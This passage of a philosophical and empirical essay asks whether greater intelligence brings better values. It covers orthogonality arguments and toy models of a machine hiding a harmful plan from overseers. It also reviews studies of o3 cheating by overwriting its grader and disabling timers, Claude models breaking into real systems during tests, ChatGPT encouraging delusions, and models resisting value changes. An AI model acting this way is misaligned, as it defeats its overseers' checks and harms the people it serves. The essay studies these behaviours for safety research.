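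A Kantian can drop the first premise as well as the third, because Kant did not think that morality consists of mind-independent facts about the world. The Kantian can say instead that any fully rational agent is subject to the moral law and able to act on it.

This would protect us less than it seems to. Kant thought the moral law takes the form of a command because imperfect beings like us may disobey it, and he doubted whether anyone had ever acted from duty alone. He also held that reason moves us with the help of a special feeling, respect for the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Morality*, scholars disagree about whether this feeling causes us to act or is only an effect of being moved. If it is the cause, a machine without feelings might understand the law perfectly without being moved to follow it.

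Armstrong mentions a similar modern argument from the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth thought that an agent must claim freedom and well-being for itself, because it needs them to pursue any goal, and that it could not then consistently deny them to other agents. But a paperclip maximiser can want freedom without believing that anyone owes it freedom. A chess player can consistently want to keep her own queen and capture her opponent's.

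Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would be easier to defend if Hume were right about motivation, but it does not require this, since an agent's other desires could be stronger than its moral beliefs. Bostrom adds that a machine might plan perfectly but lack some faculty needed to understand moral facts fully. *The Domain of Orthogonality* objects that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they rule out "a large and significant chunk" of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence. This seems right for minds that understand those truths, if the motivation is strong enough. Bostrom's point about stronger desires is the better defence, because the suggestion that a superintelligence might lack the necessary faculty fits poorly with his expectation that it would surpass us at ethics, so far as ethics depends on reasoning and evidence.

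### A moral realist's case

In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a blogger who thinks moral realism is about 85% likely gives Bostrom's thesis roughly even odds. The blogger argues that if Parfit's man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. The blogger also argues that a superintelligence would similarly see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

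Bostrom would say that this confuses intelligence with a richer kind of rationality. The blogger replies that a machine able to take over the world would have to reason well about everything, so we have no special reason to expect it to fail at ethics. Evolution shaped our minds for reproduction, yet we have used them to discover abstract mathematics and, in the blogger's view, moral truths. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser proves little, because we can also imagine a brilliant scientist who denies evolution, and nobody expects a superintelligence to do that.

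That last point is a good one, because being able to imagine something is poor evidence that it is likely. The comparison with mathematics is less convincing. Mistakes in mathematics eventually lead to contradictions or practical failures, such as a collapsed bridge, but a machine that wants only paperclips need not contradict itself or make bad predictions. Parfit stipulated that his man has no false beliefs about pain or the calendar, so the man knows that Tuesday is only a name and that the operation will hurt. If he is still irrational, getting better at finding facts and contradictions may not make him rational.

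One commenter on the essay worries that an AI unable to feel pleasure or suffering would have no access to the moral facts. The blogger suggests that such a machine might try to acquire the missing experience. If many aliens told us that "shmeasure", a feeling we had never had, was the best thing in existence, a rational person would want to try it. But that is because we already care about having good experiences. A paperclip maximiser would be interested in shmeasure only if it could help make more paperclips.

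### The professor who doesn't care

Dung thinks arguments of this kind rest on a confusion between understanding morality and wanting to follow it. A superintelligence might answer every moral question correctly and write the best papers in ethics without wanting to act on its conclusions. Like Häggström, he expects it could reconsider its goal but would normally have no motive to change it.

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that people learn to respond to the moral features of a situation and to its other features together, and that neither kind of learning develops fully without the other. As evidence, he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Dung again distinguishes abilities from goals, and replies that Railton's point concerns only abilities. This reply is too quick, because responding properly to someone's pain may include caring about it. If a mind cannot easily learn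 the rest without learning this, a callous superintelligence would be unlikely but still possible, and Railton claims no more than that. However, the evidence from psychopaths is weak, since psychopathic traits have almost no correlation with intelligence.

Dung's answer to moral realism combined with internalism is more original. Many philosophers accept only a weak internalism, which applies just to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither, so Dung makes his task harder by assuming that internalism applies to everyone. He then asks what internalists say about amoralists, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Bromwich (2013) reports that opponents of internalism cite psychopaths and people with depression as real amoralists.

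Internalists don't usually deny that such a professor could exist, but they do deny that he sincerely judges anything to be wrong. When he says "wrong", he may mean only "what other people call wrong", or he may not fully grasp the concept. Suppose a superintelligence announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism allows for this, but implies that the machine was not making a genuine moral judgement, a conclusion Dung calls "not comforting".

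This is a strong reply to anyone who relies on the definition of a moral judgement, because a definition does not limit what a machine can do. A machine that surpassed us at everything except making genuine moral judgements would be just as dangerous even if a critic insisted that it was not a superintelligence.

Dung's reply is a point about words, so it does not answer someone who makes a claim about how minds work, namely that understanding a moral truth produces a desire to act on it. Socrates held something like this view when he argued that nobody does wrong knowingly, and so did Kant, with qualifications. But the view needs evidence. Even among people, many who cheat on their taxes or their spouses seem to know that it is wrong.

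Dung thinks a critic of Bostrom has to show that a mind needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities. Current AI gives some reason to doubt that it does. In reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to become excellent at earning almost any reward they can measure, as long as the reward is not too rare. Some systems have even learned to collect points in a video game by going round in circles indefinitely. But a video game is a limited environment, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills no matter which reward it was trained on.

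### What if the argument is sound?

Even if a superintelligence that knows what is moral must act on it, we would be safe only if morality requires our survival. Häggström considers the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which says that we should maximise pleasure minus suffering. In his 2014 book, Bostrom pointed out that a superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram each second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would convert them into hedonium too.

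Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would become hedonium. But we could arrange this only if we could choose the machine's values, which we can't do if the Tall Order is true.

The blogger accepts the consequence that if it were objectively good for a superintelligence to kill us, we should not try to prevent it. Dung agrees that we probably ought not to resist. This position is consistent, but most people who hope that a superintelligence will be moral do not have this outcome in mind.

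Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true. It would mean that we live in a remarkably benign universe, where the laws of nature guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter will work for the good. But he cannot rule it out, so he thinks the possibility should somewhat reduce our estimate of the danger. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the Tall Order is true, in which case we are safe. If the risk of catastrophe is otherwise 10%, the overall risk is 7%.

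### Are cleverer people better people?

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a person with an IQ of 180 can care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals so completely, and he proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" in place of the orthogonality thesis. As historical evidence, he argues that education has improved what people want as well as helping them get it, and so helped bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

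Aaronson's main example is the Second World War. He writes that the Nazis with doctorates and professorships were mostly second-rate, while first-rate scientists such as Max Planck and David Hilbert found Hitler's ideology contemptible. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. Dung presents a similar case, saying that most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria, but then argues against its conclusion.

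Armstrong's list of brilliant people who did or supported terrible things includes other exceptions. Among them are the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the Nobel prizewinner Philipp Lenard, both committed Nazis. The list also includes Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme, and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with bombs he sent by post.

A more serious problem is how Aaronson chooses his examples. He names people but does not count them, and it is easy to decide afterwards who was first-rate. He says Martin Heidegger was exactly the sort of philosopher he would have expected to become a Nazi, but anyone can protect a theory by dismissing its counterexamples this way. Many of the scientists who left were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and the regime had driven them out of their jobs, so they had good reason to oppose Hitler however intelligent they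 were. Planck and Hilbert, who were not Jewish, stayed in Germany. Leading scientists also had more colleagues abroad than most Germans did, and those ties might have influenced their politics more than their intelligence did.

A fairer test would start with a complete list, such as every physics professor in Germany in 1932. Researchers could exclude those the Nazis persecuted, then check whether the most distinguished of the rest were less likely than their colleagues to join the party.

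Aaronson also calls the war a "civilization-scale test of the Orthogonality Thesis" and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted cleverer people. But this is a single case, and the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union.

Armstrong's list is no better as a sample. It shows that brilliance and cruelty can go together, which Aaronson does not dispute, but a handful of villains cannot show that the two are unrelated. Cleverer people may be a little kinder on average, but whether cleverer machines would be too depends on the reason. Aaronson says that education has broadened our "circles of empathy", which suggests that it extends a concern people already have. If so, education would not have this effect on a machine that lacked such concern.

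### What people expect of clever machines

Many people who have never read any philosophy are drawn to the idea that intelligence brings goodness. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, looked for this belief in nine experiments with 3,895 participants, mostly British. In one experiment, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. They also read that experts had found his or its intelligence to be either extremely high or very low. People expected both Tom and OmegaAI to be more moral when described as highly intelligent.

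Participants might have meant only that a clever machine would understand moral rules better, which is reasonable. So in later experiments, Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing what people consider wrong, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

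In one of these experiments, 362 people rated Tom or OmegaAI on seven-point scales before and after a breakthrough that greatly increased his or its intelligence. The average ratings rose by about this much:

| Rating | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Moral motivation | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.2 (not statistically significant) | 2.0 |

People therefore expected greater intelligence to make both Tom and OmegaAI care more about others, especially OmegaAI. In a final experiment, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly what the breakthrough would change. Participants again expected moral motivation to increase, but by about the same amount for Tom and OmegaAI. They also expected the more intelligent machine to be more trustworthy and more dangerous, though the results on danger were inconsistent across the nine experiments.

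The participants knew almost nothing about OmegaAI except how intelligent it was, so they may have given its intelligence more weight than they would in real life. Some comparisons also began with a machine of very low intelligence, which might be too simple to care about anyone. A participant could sensibly expect that machine to care more after the breakthrough without thinking that a superintelligence would care more than an ordinary clever machine.

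These experiments measured what people believe about machines, and Myers and Everett acknowledge that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks. But their results give us a reason to distrust our own sense that a highly intelligent machine would know better than to make nothing but paperclips, since people seem to form that impression from intelligence alone. The impression may be roughly accurate for today's AI systems. More capable systems tend to agree better with human moral judgements, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to developers' safety work. People might form the same impression of a superintelligence whose developers had skipped that work.

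## Would a system with one objective understand and respect what people want?

Stuart Russell's hypothetical climate-control machine gets rid of people to lower carbon dioxide. When he described it on BBC radio, Russell added that a rule against killing would not solve the problem. According to Inverse, he suggested that the machine might instead persuade people to have fewer children until nobody was left. This plan is slower, but it might work just as well for a machine whose only objective is to lower carbon dioxide.

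Both plans would require a very good understanding of people. The machine would have to outwit governments and armies to kill everyone, and it would have to know what parents hope for and fear to talk everyone out of having children. Surely it would also know that nobody who asked for a stable climate wanted humanity to die out.

### The singularity paradox

*What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) illustrates the paradox with scientists who order a superintelligent machine to "make all people happy". Any person would know roughly what they meant, such as good health, loving relationships and new entertainment. But the machine could instead lobotomise everyone, give them permanent smiles by plastic surgery, or feed them a daily cocktail of cocaine, ecstasy and other drugs. It could even kill everyone, since "all people are happy" is trivially true when there are no people.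 The machine picks whichever method is quickest or uses the fewest resources.

Critics have used the paradox to argue that such machines could not exist. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed giving machines emotions to guide their learning, the most fundamental being love for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that if a machine learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling faces, it might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell one from a human face.

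In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, so engineers could not build an intelligent machine and forget to add these abilities. He writes that only in a television comedy would a robot respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it. In remarks quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says that a system that pursued paperclips and ignored every other goal would be "artificially stupid".

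But in the same Popular Science essay, Pinker says that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and he uses this point to argue that smart machines need not want power. If he is right, intelligence also cannot give a second goal to a machine that has only one. A machine with a single final goal may be able to balance conflicting goals but have little use for that skill.

Pinker also thinks that no technologically sophisticated society would build such a machine and put it in charge without testing it. This is a claim about what is likely. Russell replies that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out how things could go wrong. He adds that advanced societies still had the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

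In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) claims that these stories contain a logical contradiction. The title refers to a machine that is supposed to maximise human happiness and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. If its programmers told it that its reasoning can go wrong and that this plan is an obvious example, the machine would have to reply "I don't care" for the story to make sense.

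Loosemore thinks a machine could say this only if it followed what he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and treated every conclusion it reached as final. But a superintelligence would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities can be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. This knowledge would contradict the doctrine, and Loosemore expects that the superintelligence would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more of the context into account.

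This is a good objection to a machine that wants people to be happy, in the ordinary sense, and wrongly believes the drip would achieve this. The programmers' horror would be strong evidence that it was wrong. But a machine whose objective is to maximise dopamine could admit that it is fallible, agree that the programmers had meant something else, and conclude that they made the mistake when they wrote its objective. "I don't care" would accurately describe its goals without implying that it is infallible.

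Müller and Cannon suspect that superintelligent planning would require understanding other agents' intentions and even their ethical reflections. Like Mitchell's appeal to common sense, this does not settle whether the machine would be motivated by what it understood.

### Knowing without caring

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, summed up the usual reply as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He imagined a man who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and is soon standing in a heap of ashes. The superintelligence may have understood exactly what the man wanted but been trying to do something else. That would explain the disaster even though the superintelligence was able to grant the wish and nobody had built it to hate him.

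This reply relies on the distinction in decision theory between what an agent believes and what it wants. Knowing that people want to live helps the climate machine predict when they will hide, protest or fight back, but its objective still depends only on carbon dioxide.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell gives much the same answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks says that a program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had set would have to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replies that the machine may well be aware of these problems, but that they are "none of its concern" because people left them out of its objective.

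Russell can therefore accept Brooks's point about understanding. But his own claim that the machine will be indifferent "by definition" follows only if it has a fixed objective that leaves out something people care about. Whether developers will build machines like that is a separate question.

Bensinger argues that a superintelligence would understand human values too late to correct its objective. The programmers have to write the objective at the beginning, when neither they nor the machine understand those values well. By the time the machine understands them, it already has an objective, which, as Häggström argued, it would normally have no reason to change. The programmers could tell it in advance to adopt better values once it was clever enough, but they would then have to specify what counted as better.

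### When would the machine hold back?

Even a machine that doesn't care about people may behave well if it expects them to stop it from behaving badly. Suppose the climate machine can choose between two plans. The harmful plan scores 100 if nobody stops it and 0 if somebody does. The safe plan, which relies on wind farms and new forests, always scores 60. The harmful plan's expected score is 100 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that people stop it. The machine chooses the safe plan only when this is less than 60, which requires *p* to be above 0.4.

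| Chance of being stopped | Harmful plan | Safe plan | The machine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 60 | Safe |
| 50% | 50 | 60 | Safe |
| 40% | 60 | 60 | Either |
| 20% | 80 | 60 | Harmful |
| 5% | 95 | 60 | Harmful |

A better understanding of people could make this machine behave better or worse. A naive machine might estimate a 10% chance of being stopped when the real chance was 70%, and attempt the harmful plan. A better judge of people would recognise the risk and choose the safe plan. But a still more capable machine might find a way to hide the harmful plan, lowering the chance of being stopped to 5% and the score for success to 90. The expected score would then be 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, so the machine would go ahead with the harmful plan.

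Now suppose the machine does care about people, and subtracts *c* points if the harmful plan succeeds. The plan's expected score is then (100 − *c*) × (1 − *p*). If *c* is more than 40, the score is always less than 60, so the machine chooses the safe plan even when nobody could stop it.

A machine that cares what people want and one that doesn't will both build wind farms while the chance of being stopped is high. Good behaviour under close supervision is therefore weak evidence that a machine shares our values.

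### Telling a machine to do what we mean

Designers could try to make the machine's knowledge of people matter by giving it an objective that refers to what people want. Suppose there is, as far as it knows, a chance *q* that people would mind the harmful plan very much, which would lower the plan's score by 1,000 points, and that otherwise they would not mind at all. Even if nobody could stop the plan, its expected score would be 100 − 1,000*q*, which is less than 60 whenever *q* is more than 4%. A slight suspicion that people would object is enough to deter this machine, and it has a good reason to ask them.

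Yudkowsky agreed that a machine should check its plans with its programmers, but he worried that a machine told to maximise their satisfaction might find that the most effective way was to rewire their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because a machine that is supposed to check with its programmers before it acts should have asked them before rewiring their brains.

Loosemore's question is a good one if the system must always check with its programmers before it acts. But if their satisfaction is a score the system tries to maximise, asking them what they want is only one way to raise it, and rewiring their brains might raise it further.

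Even a strict rule that a machine must ask permission can fail if the machine is good at getting people to agree. It might ask when its programmers are tired, or describe the plan in a misleadingly attractive way. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that existing AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Skill at persuasion is only part of understanding people, but these results make it harder to believe that machines without human lives must be socially inept.

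### Barnett and Yudkowsky on language models

Bensinger's story assumes that programmers give a machine its objective before it understands human values. Language models develop in roughly the opposite order. They first learn from a vast amount of human writing, and then developers train them to act as assistants. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* observes that the models have to understand concepts such as "helpfulness" and "honesty" very early, but that they could know what these words mean without being motivated by them.

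MIRI's researchers did not expect this to happen so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky approved of someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that were true, a machine that could understand its instructions would be almost powerful enough to ignore them. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would become so good at language before it could match people at science.

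In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's researchers should become somewhat more optimistic. He distinguished specifying what people want, in a form a machine can use, from getting the machine to care about it. He thought MIRI had considered both problems hard.

One of his examples is an essay by Yudkowsky about a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The man wishes for her to be further from the centre of the building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. Another is a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares, also of MIRI, discussed the film *Fantasia*. In the film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps adding water until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

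By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could usually give sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett emphasised that people could read and check its judgements about which outcomes were good, so its knowledge of right and wrong was not just internal. He expected developers would soon be able to use such answers as a "human value function", a rule for rating outcomes that was about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. This would largely solve the first problem. He did not claim that it would make a machine care about the ratings, or that MIRI had ever expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values.

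Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said that MIRI had emphasised how complicated our wishes are because all of that complexity has to get into the machine's preferences, not just its predictions. He compared GPT-4's progress to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if the machine could work but don't address the main reason it can't. Barnett answered that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was criticising.

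Asking GPT-4 about its motives could not settle the disagreement, because a language model can easily write that it cares. But Barnett is right that language models changed something important. An engineer who wanted a machine to value human welfare used to have no practical way to specify what human welfare is, and can now ask a language model.

However, a model that is reliable enough to answer questions may not be reliable enough to serve as a machine's objective. Suppose a model rates one in every 100,000 bad plans as good. Most people who asked it for advice would never notice. But a powerful planner that searched through ten million bad plans for ones the model rated as good would find about 100.

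Someone else in the discussion pointed out that a better understanding of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones. A model that clearly understands what people want also understands what gets a high score, or what people can be fooled into approving. This understanding does not determine which of these becomes the model's goal.

A year later, Barnett restated his main point. He wrote that language models understand what users mean and usually do it, and that they rarely follow instructions literally in the disastrous way the old thought experiments described. This is a stronger argument, because it concerns what models do as well as what they know. To assess it, we have to look at cases where a model could gain something by ignoring what people want.

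### Cheating that a model can recognise

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many such cases. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and most of its examples come from o3, an OpenAI model. In one task, o3 had to write a very fast program for a calculation. Its program instead found the correct answer in the scoring software's memory and returned that. o3 also disabled part of the timing mechanism, so the program seemed to take almost no time. In another task, it replaced the software that marked its answers with a version that always gave full marks.

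Earlier systems cheated too, but METR thinks ignorance could explain why. A system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners had no idea what a race was or what the game's designers intended, so it could not have known it was cheating. Ignorance is a poor explanation for o3's cheating. After o3 planned to take the answer from the scoring software, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it said no every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably said its cheating was what the user had intended.

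METR then added four different instructions to one of the tasks and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR said that the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs.

These results look very much like knowing without caring, but they could have other explanations. METR admits that o3 could probably tell that the scientific scenario was artificial, so it may have treated the task as a game in which any trick was allowed. Also, o3's answers show that it could recognise cheating when asked, but they don't show that it had considered the user's intention while it was working, just as people often see that they have behaved badly only when a friend points it out.

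METR knows of only one case of a human tester cheating like this, although testers earned more money for higher scores. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few of them did.

The cheating was rare on most tasks. METR detected it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of mostly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. The RE-Bench tasks were harder, and o3 could see the whole scoring program, which made cheating easier and may have prompted it. METR warns that it probably missed some cases, because each of its two detection methods missed cheating that the other found in another model's runs.

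Developers could penalise a model whenever they catch it cheating, but METR fears this would partly teach it to cheat in ways they can't detect. The climate machine has the same incentive, since it can avoid being stopped either by choosing the safe plan or by hiding the harmful one.

### Pleasing the grader or the user

METR didn't reward o3 for its scores, so the model's tendency to cheat must have come from its training. It may have picked up some bad habits, or it may have learned to aim for whatever it thought a grader (the person or program that scores a model's work during training) would reward.

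*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes a way to test for the second possibility. If a model is seeking reward, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. Suppose researchers convince a model that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops in the programming language Python. If the model starts to write list comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have assumed that users like them too and be trying to help.

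The researchers therefore taught models that the grader preferred one thing and the users or developers preferred another, by training them on invented documents that presented these preferences as facts. A model that aims to help should then follow the users' preferences, while one that seeks reward should follow the grader's.

The researchers tried this on versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run, none of which had received safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. Misunderstanding people probably doesn't fully explain this, because the researchers had taught each version both what its users or developers wanted and what the grader would reward.

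The result does not show how often released models would do the same, since developers normally add safety training. It also does not show that o3 had a single objective. A model can lean towards what its grader rewards and still have many other tendencies, whereas the climate machine would give up anything for a slightly better score.

### Failing to notice what matters

A machine that doesn't care about people may also fail to check things that a caring one would. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. If the models had simply believed what they were told, they would have been doing what the testers wanted.

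Anthropic did not think the false instructions fully excused the models' behavior. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. It also arranged for METR to investigate independently.

Ignorance and indifference are hard to separate in these incidents. Someone who is about to demolish a building will search it carefully if they care whether anyone is inside. If they don't search it and somebody dies, their ignorance is partly a result of their indifference. Similarly, if values guide attention, as Heylighen argues, a model that cared more about not harming strangers might have looked harder at the evidence that they were real.

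Predictions and objectives are therefore harder to separate in practice than in the example of the climate machine, because real machines have to decide what to find out, while the climate machine already knew the chance of being stopped. This doesn't make an indifferent superintelligence safe. It would still learn whatever about people was useful for its own purposes, though it might be surprisingly ignorant of things that mattered only to us.

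Such incidents seem to be rare. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more. The models also lacked the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models.

In ordinary use, models usually do what people mean, as Barnett says, and even METR found no cheating in more than 99% of o3's runs on HCAST. But doing what people mean is not always good for them. *Wouldn’t AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that ChatGPT seems to know that people with psychosis should take their medication and sleep regularly, yet has talked some of them out of taking it and encouraged their delusions. The page treats this as another case of knowing without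 caring. ChatGPT could also have been giving users what they seemed to want at that moment, which an assistant might learn to do if its training rewarded it for pleasing them.

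## Do values, emotions and consistency grow with ability in AI systems?

We cannot tell from a few cases of cheating or bad advice whether more capable models have better values, or whether they have values at all. A chatbot that gives a kind answer might have a stable preference for kindness, or it might be repeating a phrase that often follows such a question. Researchers can look for stable preferences by asking a model many questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. By testing both weak and strong models, they can also see whether consistency grows with ability.

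### Preferences in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 language models in this way in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They drew up 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they concentrated on the most informative ones and asked about each repeatedly, with the options in both orders.

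They then tried to find a utility function that would explain the answers. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so each event gets two numbers: an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The chance that the model prefers event *x* to event *y* is then:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

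Here Φ is the standard bell-curve formula for turning a distance into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and property rights for AIs have an average utility of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The better such numbers predict a model's choices, the more consistent its preferences are.

They predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately, with capability measured by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring Rome to camping, camping to home, and home to Rome. A model that chose by coin toss would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three events, while the largest models had them in less than 1%.

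Larger models also came closer to meeting von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for gambles. The value they put on a gamble was close to the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability, even when the researchers did not state the probabilities. For instance, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average for the individual candidates. Larger models also tended to value situations according to the outcomes they could lead to, as an agent with instrumental goals would.

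A model may choose A over B when asked and still not act on that preference, so Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option to which they had given the highest utility, so their stated preferences and free answers were connected, but only loosely.

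### What do the models prefer?

As models became more capable, their preferences became more alike, even when different companies made them. Most had similar, left-leaning political preferences. Larger models also tended to have preferences against AIs gaining power by force, though there were exceptions.

Less reassuringly, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two events had reversed, and larger models objected more to reversals of their strongest preferences. This is roughly what we would expect from Häggström's argument about goal preservation, although Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that today's models actively resist changes to their values.

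Larger models may be more consistent at any one moment but still show a well-known human inconsistency over time. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or a different sum later, its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's choices tend to, and this curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The researchers emphasise that hyperbolic discounting gives considerable weight to the distant future, but it also makes preferences change as time passes. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, and then take the $1,000 when the year is up.

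### Do the answers depend on the wording?

Critics of this kind of research object that a model's answers shift with the wording of the question, so they may not reveal any lasting preference. Mazeika and colleagues accept that framing affects both people and models, and they swapped the order of the options to allow for it. But with this method, a model that always answered "A" would seem indifferent between all the events, because it would choose each one half the time. If larger models are only better at ignoring the order, they will seem to have firmer preferences even if they care no more about the events.

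The format also has no option for "no preference", so a slight leaning towards one answer, repeated many times, can look like a settled opinion.

The researchers calculated the ten-to-one figure for American and Japanese lives without needing to ask GPT-4o whether it would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person. They measured its utility for saving different numbers of people and fitted the curve U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, where *N* is the number of lives, *a* is how strongly utility depends on that number, and *b* is how much the model favours the group. An exchange rate of ten requires *b* to be 2.3 higher for Japan if *a* is 1 for both countries, but only 0.23 higher if *a* is 0.1. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a weak national preference when the model's utility depends very little on how many people are saved.

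Mazeika and colleagues also report that a model like GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. They treat the pattern in its choices as the real preference and the denial as misleading. The contradiction could equally be evidence that its answers depend on how the question is asked.

These objections weaken the claims about particular values more than the claim about consistency. Wording effects would not easily produce a ranking of 500 events with almost no circular preferences, or one that also predicted choices between gambles. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from a model's internal activity, more accurately in larger models. Something in these models ranks outcomes fairly consistently, but it is much less certain that the same ranking would guide a model through a month of unsupervised work.

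### Are the remaining mistakes systematic?

A paperclip maximiser would make the same kind of "mistake" every time, from its makers' point of view, because it would always be steering towards paperclips. An AI system could also fail erratically, doing one harmful thing today and a different one tomorrow, without aiming at anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure is more common by dividing a model's errors into two parts:

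error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance is called error-incoherence. Consider three sets of bathroom scales, each of which weighs a 70-kilogram person twice:

| Scales | Readings | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
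| First | 73, 73 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| Second | 67, 73 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Third | 71, 75 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The first set is consistently wrong, like a machine with the wrong goal, while the second is right on average but unreliable.

The researchers gave models science questions, general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, and usually collected at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors came from variance. This isn't only because harder questions usually need more thought, since the pattern also appeared among attempts at the same question. When a model happened to think for longer than usual, its accuracy was about the same but its mistakes were more erratic. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked one question about being disconnected.

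In the Qwen3 family of open models, larger models made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe this last trend as noisy.

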